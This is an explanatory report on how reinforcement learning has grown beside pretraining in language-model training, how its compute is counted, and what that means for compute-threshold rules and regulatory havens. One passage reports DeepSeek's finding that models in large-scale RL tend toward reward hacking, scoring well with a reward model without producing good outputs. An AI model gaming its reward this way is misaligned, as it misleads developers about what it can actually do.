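# Reinforcement-Learning Compute and the Question of Reaching Frontier AI Without a Pretraining Run

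## What are pretraining and reinforcement learning, and why did rules focus on the pretraining run?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. All later training is called post-training. The part of post-training that has grown most since 2024 is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

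Governments began writing rules for the most capable models in 2023, when pretraining used nearly all the computing power that went into a model, so they designed the rules with the pretraining run in mind. If much of a model's ability now comes from later training such as RL, a country with light rules might import a pretrained model, do the later training itself and end up near the frontier without ever hosting the kind of run the rules were meant to cover.

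### Pretraining and the base model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network produces a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, software feeds the network real text, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens.

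Pretraining produces a base model. The model has learned a good deal of grammar, facts, programming languages and reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. But it only continues text, so it may not do what a user requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it produced further questions and answers about socks and enlightenment.

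Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described what became the standard remedy. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 such prompts with their answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on examples of the wanted behaviour. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used RL to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, gave an orderly reply to the question about socks, though it still accepted the premise.

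A reward model is imperfect because it only estimates what people like. For some tasks, a program can check answers more reliably, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk at Cornell University, lists training on such checks, or "RL with verifiable rewards", as the third main method of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. This is the kind of RL that has grown so large.

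### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the fullest published accounts of how such training works. The figures below come from that paper, in particular from the training of an experimental model, R1-Zero.

A coding task might be to write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns on a road map. The training software draws this task from a large collection of RL environments, each of which combines a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a check that scores the result. The model attempts the task many times. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks its tokens with some randomness, so some may use a sound method while others go wrong. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per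 question and limited each to 32,768 tokens, later raising the limit to 65,536.

Next comes the scoring. A compiler turns each program into something that runs, and a set of test cases shows whether it gives correct results. Say that a program which passes all the tests scores 1, that any other scores 0, and that 4 of the 16 pass. The average score of the group is then 0.25. The software compares each rollout with that average, using a quantity called the advantage:

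advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

With 4 passes in 16, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The software then updates the weights so that tokens in the passing rollouts become somewhat more probable in similar situations and tokens in the failing rollouts somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantage. DeepSeek's method also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which the company replaced with a newer copy every 400 steps. The updated model then gets new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

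Each step in R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), Meta researchers and their co-authors use a common setup for work on this scale. They split their chips into generators, which produce rollouts, and trainers, which update the weights and send them back to the generators.

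The model learns only from the scores its rollouts receive, so the method needs tasks with reliable checks but doesn't need worked solutions. Rollouts are compared within a group, so when every one succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the task has no effect on the weights, as Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. The same happens when every rollout fails. A task is therefore useful only while the model gets it right some of the time, so the model must already have some ability when RL starts.

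DeepSeek preferred compilers and answer keys to a reward model here because its researchers found that models in large-scale RL are prone to "reward hacking". They learn to produce outputs that score well with the reward model without being good. Rule-based checks are harder, though not impossible, to fool.

### From a finishing touch to a main stage

For several years, post-training used little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine performing a million billion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and RL took 60, together less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

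The effect on users was still large. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. The small model had become more helpful, but not necessarily more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3 on a range of standard language tasks.

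OpenAI found much the same with its next major model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version that had gone through RL from human feedback, using the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Scores rose on some exams, such as the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school (57.5% to 67.5%), and fell on others, such as SAT mathematics (91.4% to 86.2%). Multiple-choice questions suit base models, so the comparison may slightly overstate the base model's ability. Still, anyone writing rules in 2023 had good reason to think that pretraining determined what a model could do and post-training determined how it behaved.

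That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with RL compute and with the time it spent reasoning on each problem. People who compared answers without knowing their source preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary language tasks.

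OpenAI compared two products, which may have differed in more than RL. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, isolated the effect of RL better. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its existing base model, V3, without supervised fine-tuning first. During training, the accuracy of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam. Its answers also grew longer and began to include self-checks and second approaches, although nobody had supplied examples of either. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this RL run used about 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

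R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning and did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it released for general use, by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and RL, and it brought back reward models for tasks without a checkable answer. The evidence for large gains from RL was thus strongest in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

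Other developers followed quickly. Lambert says large-scale RL became central to post-training with R1. Citing an outside estimate, he told the Cornell audience in November 2026 that post-training now takes most of the compute at a frontier laboratory.

### Why the pretraining run became the marker

Regulators worried about dangerous models would ideally classify them by capability. But as Belfield (2025) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then, someone may already have misused or stolen it. Policing its use would also be hard, because running a single copy takes so little computing power that authorities would struggle to find every copy. A rule that takes effect early needs a quantity that officials can know in advance and that correlates with capability.

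Training compute was a good basis for rules because researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used in pretraining and the accuracy of the resulting model's predictions. Models that predicted better also tended to perform better on practical tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using training compute as a legal trigger. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and must do so anyway to plan the budget. An outside party, such as a cloud company, can verify the amount without seeing the model's design or data. Cutting compute to stay below a threshold generally means accepting a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small firms, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, compared with $7 million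 for a run a tenth that size.

Policymakers adopted the idea. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

Large training runs were also easier to regulate because they depended on chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace, but chips are not. A large run at the time needed thousands of specialised chips in one place, drawing up to dozens of megawatts, in a building the size of several football fields that needed permits and a grid connection. The chip supply chain was also very narrow, with one company, TSMC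 in Taiwan, manufacturing the large majority of the most advanced chips. A few conspicuous sites are far easier to watch than millions of copies of a file, but Sastry and colleagues do not claim that this makes AI training transparent. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

Such runs were also rare, so a regulator would have had few to track. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that only a few companies could carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, because each took months and a large share of the company's machines.

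These were all reasons to count training compute. Heim and Koessler went further and recommended counting only pretraining, although they acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They recommended this because the scaling laws described pretraining, because many downstream firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and because fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. The EU's lawmakers did not fully agree, and a recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning in the total.

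The recommendation was reasonable at the time, but the third reason, which was true of the industry in early 2024, no longer holds. Heim and Koessler warned that pretraining might become less decisive for a model's final capabilities, which would make compute a poorer guide to risk, but they expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI announced o1 four months after their paper appeared.

### Havens and open weights

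When AI rules apply only in certain places, developers may move to avoid them. A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction whose rules on AI development are lighter than those of the main AI-producing states and which could attract developers for that reason. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for binding rules on the most advanced models, already listed "regulatory flight" among the ways such rules could backfire. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a developer might move its whole business to a place with lower standards, or might stay where it is and send only its computing jobs there. According to Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, governments also use their AI rules to compete with one another, and companies behave strategically in that competition.

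At least one government now advertises itself as a place without AI rules. President Javier Milei of Argentina told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence." ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026) reports that he also wants to cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries, which the Senate had not yet approved in early November. The offer relies on Patagonia's cold air, wind and gas as much as on the absence of rules. So far it is mostly an offer, and a Polish energy company that plans a $3 billion data centre there had yet to find a customer. Argentina is seeking data centres in general, not specifically for post-training, but a data centre full of AI chips can be used for either pretraining or post-training.

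A haven that wanted to skip pretraining would need a model to start from, and many are free to download. A model has open weights if anyone may download its weights, though a licence may still restrict their use. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, anywhere, and train it further with RL or any other method. It is much less clear whether a place that never hosts a pretraining run can produce a frontier-level model this way. A frontier-level model is one comparable with the best publicly available models across a broad range of tests, not only in mathematics or code.

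## Where does pretraining end now, and how is the compute of each stage counted?

Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL still happen in roughly that order, but the boundaries between them have blurred. A country that hosts no pretraining run may still host training that closely resembles one, and a model that arrives there as "pretrained" may already have had much of the training that used to come later. The measured size of each stage also depends on the unit used, and the results differ by more than one might expect.

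### How the stages have run together

Many developers now put a stage between pretraining and post-training, which they call mid-training or continued pretraining. The model still learns to predict the next token. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the data shifting from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls almost to zero. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers use the stage to teach models to handle longer texts. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

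Continued pretraining matters for a haven because a developer can do it on someone else's model. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, did this with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the model's pretraining on data dominated by code, then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then RL. To test whether continued pretraining helps RL, Cursor also gave a smaller model three different amounts of it, each followed by the same fine-tuning and the same RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in RL. The result is only suggestive because it comes from three versions of one small model, but it gives anyone planning heavy RL on an imported model a reason to do some continued pretraining first.

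Worked solutions to problems used to be post-training data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of including them in pretraining. The team pretrained several 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, mathematics and code. For the others, questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the mix. The team then put the first model and one that had seen a large and varied set of reasoning data through the same fine-tuning and RL. The model pretrained with reasoning data averaged 56.66% on eight tests of mathematics, science and code, compared with 37.92% for the model pretrained without it.

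Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning data for the model pretrained without reasoning data, which raised its average after fine-tuning from 26.62% to 34.01%. That was still below the 37.33% scored by the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data, which had the normal amount of fine-tuning data. They didn't increase the RL, so a much longer RL run might still have closed the gap.

RL can also start before pretraining has finished. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) reports the results of applying RL to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points during pretraining on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical. After RL, a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens solved about 18% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K on a single attempt (pass@1), up from about 2%. From about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well on this test as fine-tuning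 followed by RL. On harder competition problems, RL alone added 5 to 10 percentage points but never caught up with training on worked solutions. When RL was applied to the earliest copies, some repeats of the same run improved a lot and others hardly at all, and the published figures for those copies come from the best of four repeats.

The output of RL-trained models also goes back into pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a stronger, post-trained model rewrites pretraining text and judges the continuations that the new model proposes. The new model learns from those judgments by RL during pretraining. Some of the reasoning data that Akter and colleagues used also came from stronger "teacher" models. The compute one developer uses for RL can therefore improve a later pretraining run, including another developer's.

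Post-training for a single released model can include several RL runs. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other areas, each with its own fine-tuning and RL. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the experts would have given each token. The student generates rollouts as in RL, but learns from these probabilities rather than from a score for the finished answer. Whether distillation counts toward RL compute depends on the accounting convention.

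### Counting the operations

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. To process one token, a model needs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, the software also has to work backwards through the network and find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. Hence the standard estimate:

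pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of weights but use only a few for each token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but its compute per token depends on the 32 billion that are active.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, give the matching estimate for RL. The model has to generate each token of a rollout, at 2 operations per parameter, before it can train on it, at 6:

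RL FLOP ≈ 8 × active parameters × rollout tokens

In a hypothetical RL run, a model with 32 billion active parameters attempts 1,000 tasks 16 times each per step, and the average rollout is 30,000 tokens long. Each step therefore generates 1,000 × 16 × 30,000 = 4.8 × 10^8 tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, a step takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and 1,000 steps take about 1.2 × 10^23. Pretraining the same model on 15.5 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, takes about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The RL run uses about 4% as much compute as pretraining.

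The number of parameters cancels out of this ratio, so it depends only on the two token counts. RL uses as many FLOP as pretraining when the rollouts contain three-quarters as many tokens as the pretraining data. In the example, that would take about 11.6 trillion tokens, or about 24,000 steps. The ratio would then be 1, and RL would make up 50% of the total compute.

By the same arithmetic, continued pretraining can easily use more compute than the RL that follows it. Training this model on another trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1.5 times as much as the thousand steps of RL.

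The factor of 8 is a minimum. Some methods, including the one DeepSeek used for R1, compare the model with a reference copy, which must also process every rollout. Where no program can check an answer, a second language model often grades it against a written list of criteria. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes this as the way developers extend RL to subjects such as health advice. The system also discards some rollouts after generating them, for instance when all attempts at a task succeed. The table adds these three sources of compute to the example one at a time. It assumes a grader as large as the model itself and, in the last row, one discarded rollout for every rollout used.

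| Included in the count | FLOP per token trained on | RL-to-pretraining ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and training | 8 × active parameters | 4.1% |
| Plus a reference copy | 10 × active parameters | 5.2% |
| Plus a grader model | 12 × active parameters | 6.2% |
| Plus discarded rollouts, generated and graded | 16 × active parameters | 8.3% |

So two honest counts of the same run's compute can differ by a factor of two. Both formulas also leave out attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, so it makes up a larger share of the compute in long rollouts.

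The count doesn't include the environments. A coding task needs a computer on which the model can edit files and run programs. Most environments run on servers with ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines in a single cluster, each a full development environment with its own browser, and start more than 500 a second.

FLOP also doesn't measure how much a model has learned. *RL Excursions* compared 5 rollouts per question with 64. The two usually ended at similar accuracy, although each step with 64 used far more compute and using 5 was more compute-efficient early on.

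### Generators, trainers and outdated rollouts

In the simplest arrangement, a group of chips generates a batch of rollouts, stops, updates the weights and begins again. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so most of the chips sit idle until the longest one finishes. Splitting the chips into generators and trainers is meant to avoid this. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an arrangement that modern systems increasingly use, in which the generators produce rollouts without pause. The trainers update the weights as soon as enough rollouts have come in, then send the new weights to the generators while generation continues.

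The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly small system. A few machines train the model, a larger number generate rollouts, and finished rollouts collect in a buffer between them. Separate services score the answers. An answer that the checker cannot score gets zero, but if the infrastructure fails, the system tries again so that the model isn't penalised for a crashed server. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection AI, describes the same design at a much larger scale. That system used up to 8,576 chips for generation and up to 1,920 for training, with 110,000 rollouts in progress at once. A weight update took 12 seconds.

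When generation and training run without pausing, rollouts go out of date. The trainer may update the weights several times before it uses a rollout, so it learns from the attempts of an older version of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a rollout is being generated from the delay while it waits in the buffer, and finds that a larger lag slows early learning. *GAC* (2026) reports that very old rollouts can make training unstable. Cursor limits the problem by giving generators new weights in the middle of a rollout, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent version.

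Cursor can transfer the weights of a trillion-parameter model frequently because each RL update changes them only slightly. It sends just the differences, which compress to a few gigabytes. The trainer uploads them to ordinary cloud storage, and generator clusters in the United States and Europe download them and rebuild the full weights without a direct connection to the training cluster.

This weakens one reason for watching the pretraining run, which is that it needs thousands of chips in one conspicuous place. Patel and AJ argued in 2025 that RL needs a lot of compute but not in the same location, and pointed to INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect trained on machines spread around the world. In the Beam run, less than a fifth of the chips updated weights. A developer could put those chips in one country and the generators in several others, and it would be hard to say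 which country had hosted the run.

### Operations, chip-hours and money

In practice, generation takes most of the chip time in RL, although by the formula it accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic (2 operations out of 8). Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate them one at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch weights from memory and then does little arithmetic with them. In pretraining, the whole text is known beforehand, so the chip can apply each weight it fetches to thousands of tokens at once. Generators process many rollouts in parallel so that each fetch serves all of them, but memory limits how many they can hold.

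The best public measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that RL for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and that the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for rollouts, even though the system was already asynchronous. *ReFlow* (2026) attributes part of such idle time to the fixed division of chips between generation and training, which cannot adapt as rollouts get longer or shorter.

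*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured chip-hours and energy for every stage of Olmo 3, so the units can be compared on a single model. The RL trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, which at 8 operations per parameter per token is about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about half a percent of the roughly 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain on more than 5 trillion tokens, though counting discarded rollouts would raise the share somewhat. But the part of post-training that included this training, nearly all of it RL, took about 97,000 chip-hours, or 9% of pretraining's 1.05 million, and used about 7% as much energy as pretraining.

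The gap between half a percent and 9% is nearly twentyfold. If the example run above were equally inefficient, its 4% of the FLOP would become something like 80% of the chip-hours. Olmo 3 is a research project, and large companies probably waste less, but how much less is not public. Converting between FLOP and chip-hours is therefore risky. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a summary of an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, gives 140,000 chip-hours for the reasoning phase of an Nvidia model and equates them with about 10^23 FLOP. Applying the same rate to Olmo 3's chip-hours would overestimate its FLOP by a factor of about fourteen.

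Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure, because different types of chip do different amounts of computation in an hour. Morrison and colleagues list separately the 4.9 million hours that the project used on older AMD chips to generate synthetic training data and filter out tasks that were already too easy for the model. Neither the pretraining total nor the RL total includes these hours.

Measuring a stage by its cost in money includes still more, such as the ordinary processors that run the environments and the specialists who write tasks and grading criteria. Some of the compute, however, costs almost nothing. Patel and AJ report that at least one laboratory generates training data on chips that serve customers by day and would otherwise stand idle in quiet hours. This work adds as many FLOP as it would anywhere else but very little to the bill.

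The count also depends on whether it includes experiments. For Olmo 3, trial runs, failed runs and tests of alternatives took 82% of all chip-hours, excluding data generation. For RL, the proportion was over 90%. Counting everything, RL used 1.4 million of the project's 8.34 million chip-hours, or 17%. An RL budget that includes experiments is several times larger than the compute used for the run that produced the released model.

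A claim that a developer now spends as much on RL as on pretraining could therefore refer to FLOP, chip-hours or money, and to either the final run or the whole programme. As The Decoder points out, even "reasoning training" has no precise definition, and it isn't always clear whether published estimates include supervised fine-tuning. Legal thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, use the unit in which RL usually looks smallest.

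## How large have reinforcement-learning runs become beside pretraining?

In January 2025 the best-documented RL run took about 4% as much chip time as the pretraining before it. In May 2026 Cursor said that its own continued pretraining and RL on an imported model made up 85% of the finished model's compute. That is more than five times the compute used to pretrain the imported model. The record between the two is patchy. A few developers have disclosed figures in technical reports, executives and employees have made remarks at launches or on social media, and outsiders have estimated much of the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published very little that allows a direct comparison.

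### The first reasoning models

Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL run at 3.75% of pretraining, citing DeepSeek's paper for the run's 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Those numbers imply about 2.7 million chip-hours of pretraining, so the percentage is a ratio of chip time. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the RL run cost around $200,000.

The share in FLOP was probably smaller. If all of the run's 5.3 million rollouts had reached DeepSeek's highest limit of 65,536 tokens, that would be about 350 billion tokens. V3, the base model, has 37 billion active parameters. At 10 FLOP per active parameter per token (counting the reference copy), the run would have taken 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to pretrain V3. With a more realistic average of, say, 10,000 tokens per rollout, the share would be 0.7%.

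In May 2025 Epoch AI cited a much higher outside estimate. Ege Erdil estimated that the RL for R1, the released model, used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute, and generated some 2 trillion tokens. R1 and R1-Zero had separate RL training, so their figures needn't match. But Erdil's token count is nearly six times the most that R1-Zero's run could have generated, which suggests the estimate was too high. For many other models, outside estimates like this are the only figures available.

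Two other early reasoning models used even less RL in proportion. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from a model that Meta had pretrained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's disclosed chip-hours that RL added less than 1% to that. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates less than 0.01%. Both models did well on reasoning tests, and Nvidia's scored about as well as R1 and o1. However, Nvidia and Microsoft had first used supervised fine-tuning to train them on worked reasoning from stronger models (R1 for Nvidia, OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft). They needed little RL partly because other developers had already used RL to train those stronger models, so their small shares are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier.

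For OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, only the ratio of their training compute is public, not the size of either run. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1, but didn't say what kind of compute the chart measured. Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute. The first version of o1 on the chart had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already solved around 25% of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam, which would be very unlikely for a model with so little training in total. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1, which is very fast for a tenfold increase.

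In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Epoch AI that spending on the RL stage was still "small for all players" and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. R1-Zero's $200,000 falls within that range. He added that companies were quickly working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars, which by Epoch AI's conversion means more than 10^26 FLOP. In June 2025, Patel and Kourabi's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the laboratories' RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining.

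### Grok 4 and the claim of parity

A month later Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4. The Information reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL as it had for its previous model, Grok 3. Its launch material also put the RL on a par with pretraining, which no leading developer had claimed before. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*, xAI had used its 200,000-chip cluster to refine the model's reasoning "at pretraining scale".

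Other statements from the launch are harder to reconcile. R&D World reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, credited the cluster with ten times more RL compute than any rival model. That is a different comparison, and xAI could hardly check it, since its rivals don't publish their totals. Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If pretraining was unchanged between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and Grok 4's RL equalled its pretraining and was ten times Grok 3's, then Grok 3's RL was about a tenth of pretraining. Total compute would have risen from 1.1 times the pretraining amount to 2 times, which is less than double. Musk's second tenfold increase therefore makes sense for RL alone but not for training as a whole.

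xAI may also have meant equal chip time rather than equal FLOP, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. To estimate costs, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. At the middle of both ranges, equal chip time would mean half as many FLOP for RL as for pretraining. Across the full ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from about one-seventh to one and a third. Epoch AI made these assumptions for Chinese companies, so they are only a rough guide to xAI's much larger cluster.

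Quantum Zeitgeist also relays the claim that improvements to infrastructure and algorithms made the training six times more compute-efficient. If xAI counted those improvements in its tenfold increase, the actual number of operations grew less than twofold. It is unclear from xAI's public statements whether it did. Grok 4 is reasonable evidence that by mid-2025 a leading developer gave RL about as much machine time as pretraining, but weak evidence that the two used equal FLOP.

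### DeepSeek passes a tenth

DeepSeek's next, more modest disclosure came in December 2025, when *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gave a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Because this figure compares costs, it is more comparable to R1-Zero's 3.75% of chip time than to a share of FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining V3 cost about $6 million, so 10% would be $600,000 or a little more.

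However, R1-Zero's 3.75% covers a single RL run, while V3.2's budget covers all post-training. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train a specialist model for each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further RL steps. Some of the increase since R1-Zero therefore comes from counting more stages.

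V3.2 also had a round of continued pretraining on 944 billion tokens, mainly to adapt the model to a form of attention that needs less compute. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek describes this round as continued pretraining, so it falls outside the post-training budget. A company that imported V3 and did the same work would probably count it as its own further training.

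DeepSeek considered the 10% large by the standards of open models. It said too little post-training compute was part of the reason open models were falling further behind closed ones on hard tasks. Five months earlier, xAI had talked of parity between reinforcement-learning and pretraining compute.

### Cursor's Composer models

The highest ratios come from Cursor, which did not pretrain the models it started from. The company said in early 2026 that post-training for its coding model Composer 1.5 used more compute than the base model's pretraining, but gave no amount for either.

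Cursor's next model, Composer 2, allows a better estimate because its starting model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is known. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. After the connection became public, Cursor employee Lee Robinson posted that the base accounted for only "~1/4" of the finished model's compute and Cursor's own training for the rest (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) paraphrases this as a quarter of the pretraining, rather than a quarter of the total compute.

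The other three-quarters includes continued pretraining as well as RL. Moonshot refers to Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" in its post about the launch, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes both stages. Robinson's figure doesn't show how much of the three-quarters went to each.

To turn the shares into FLOP, one has to know what went into the base. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to its report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it then trained that model on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, followed by about 0.7 trillion tokens of longer material. With 32 billion active parameters:

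base compute ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (31.2 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If this is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor's part was about 1.8 × 10^25. But Robinson's fraction was approximate, and he didn't say whether he was counting operations or chip time. The next table shows how much the estimate changes with different readings of his fraction. The last row assumes that Cursor's training performed half as many operations per chip-hour as Moonshot's pretraining.

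| Reading of "~1/4" | Cursor's training (FLOP) | Composer 2 in total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 25% of FLOP | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 30% of FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 20% of FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 25% of chip time | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The estimate for the base also leaves out Moonshot's own post-training. Cursor may have included experiments or discarded rollouts in its share, and it presumably had to estimate Moonshot's compute from published token counts, as above.

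The implied token counts support the view that most of Cursor's part was RL. If all of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP had gone into continued pretraining, Cursor would have needed about 94 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used over the whole life of the model. That is hard to believe for a specialised, code-heavy stage, which is also a reason to prefer Robinson's words to The Decoder's paraphrase. If all of it had gone into RL, Cursor would have needed about 70 trillion rollout tokens at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, or 200 times the most that R1-Zero could have generated. The true number may be well below that, since the factor of 8 leaves out attention, graders and discarded attempts.

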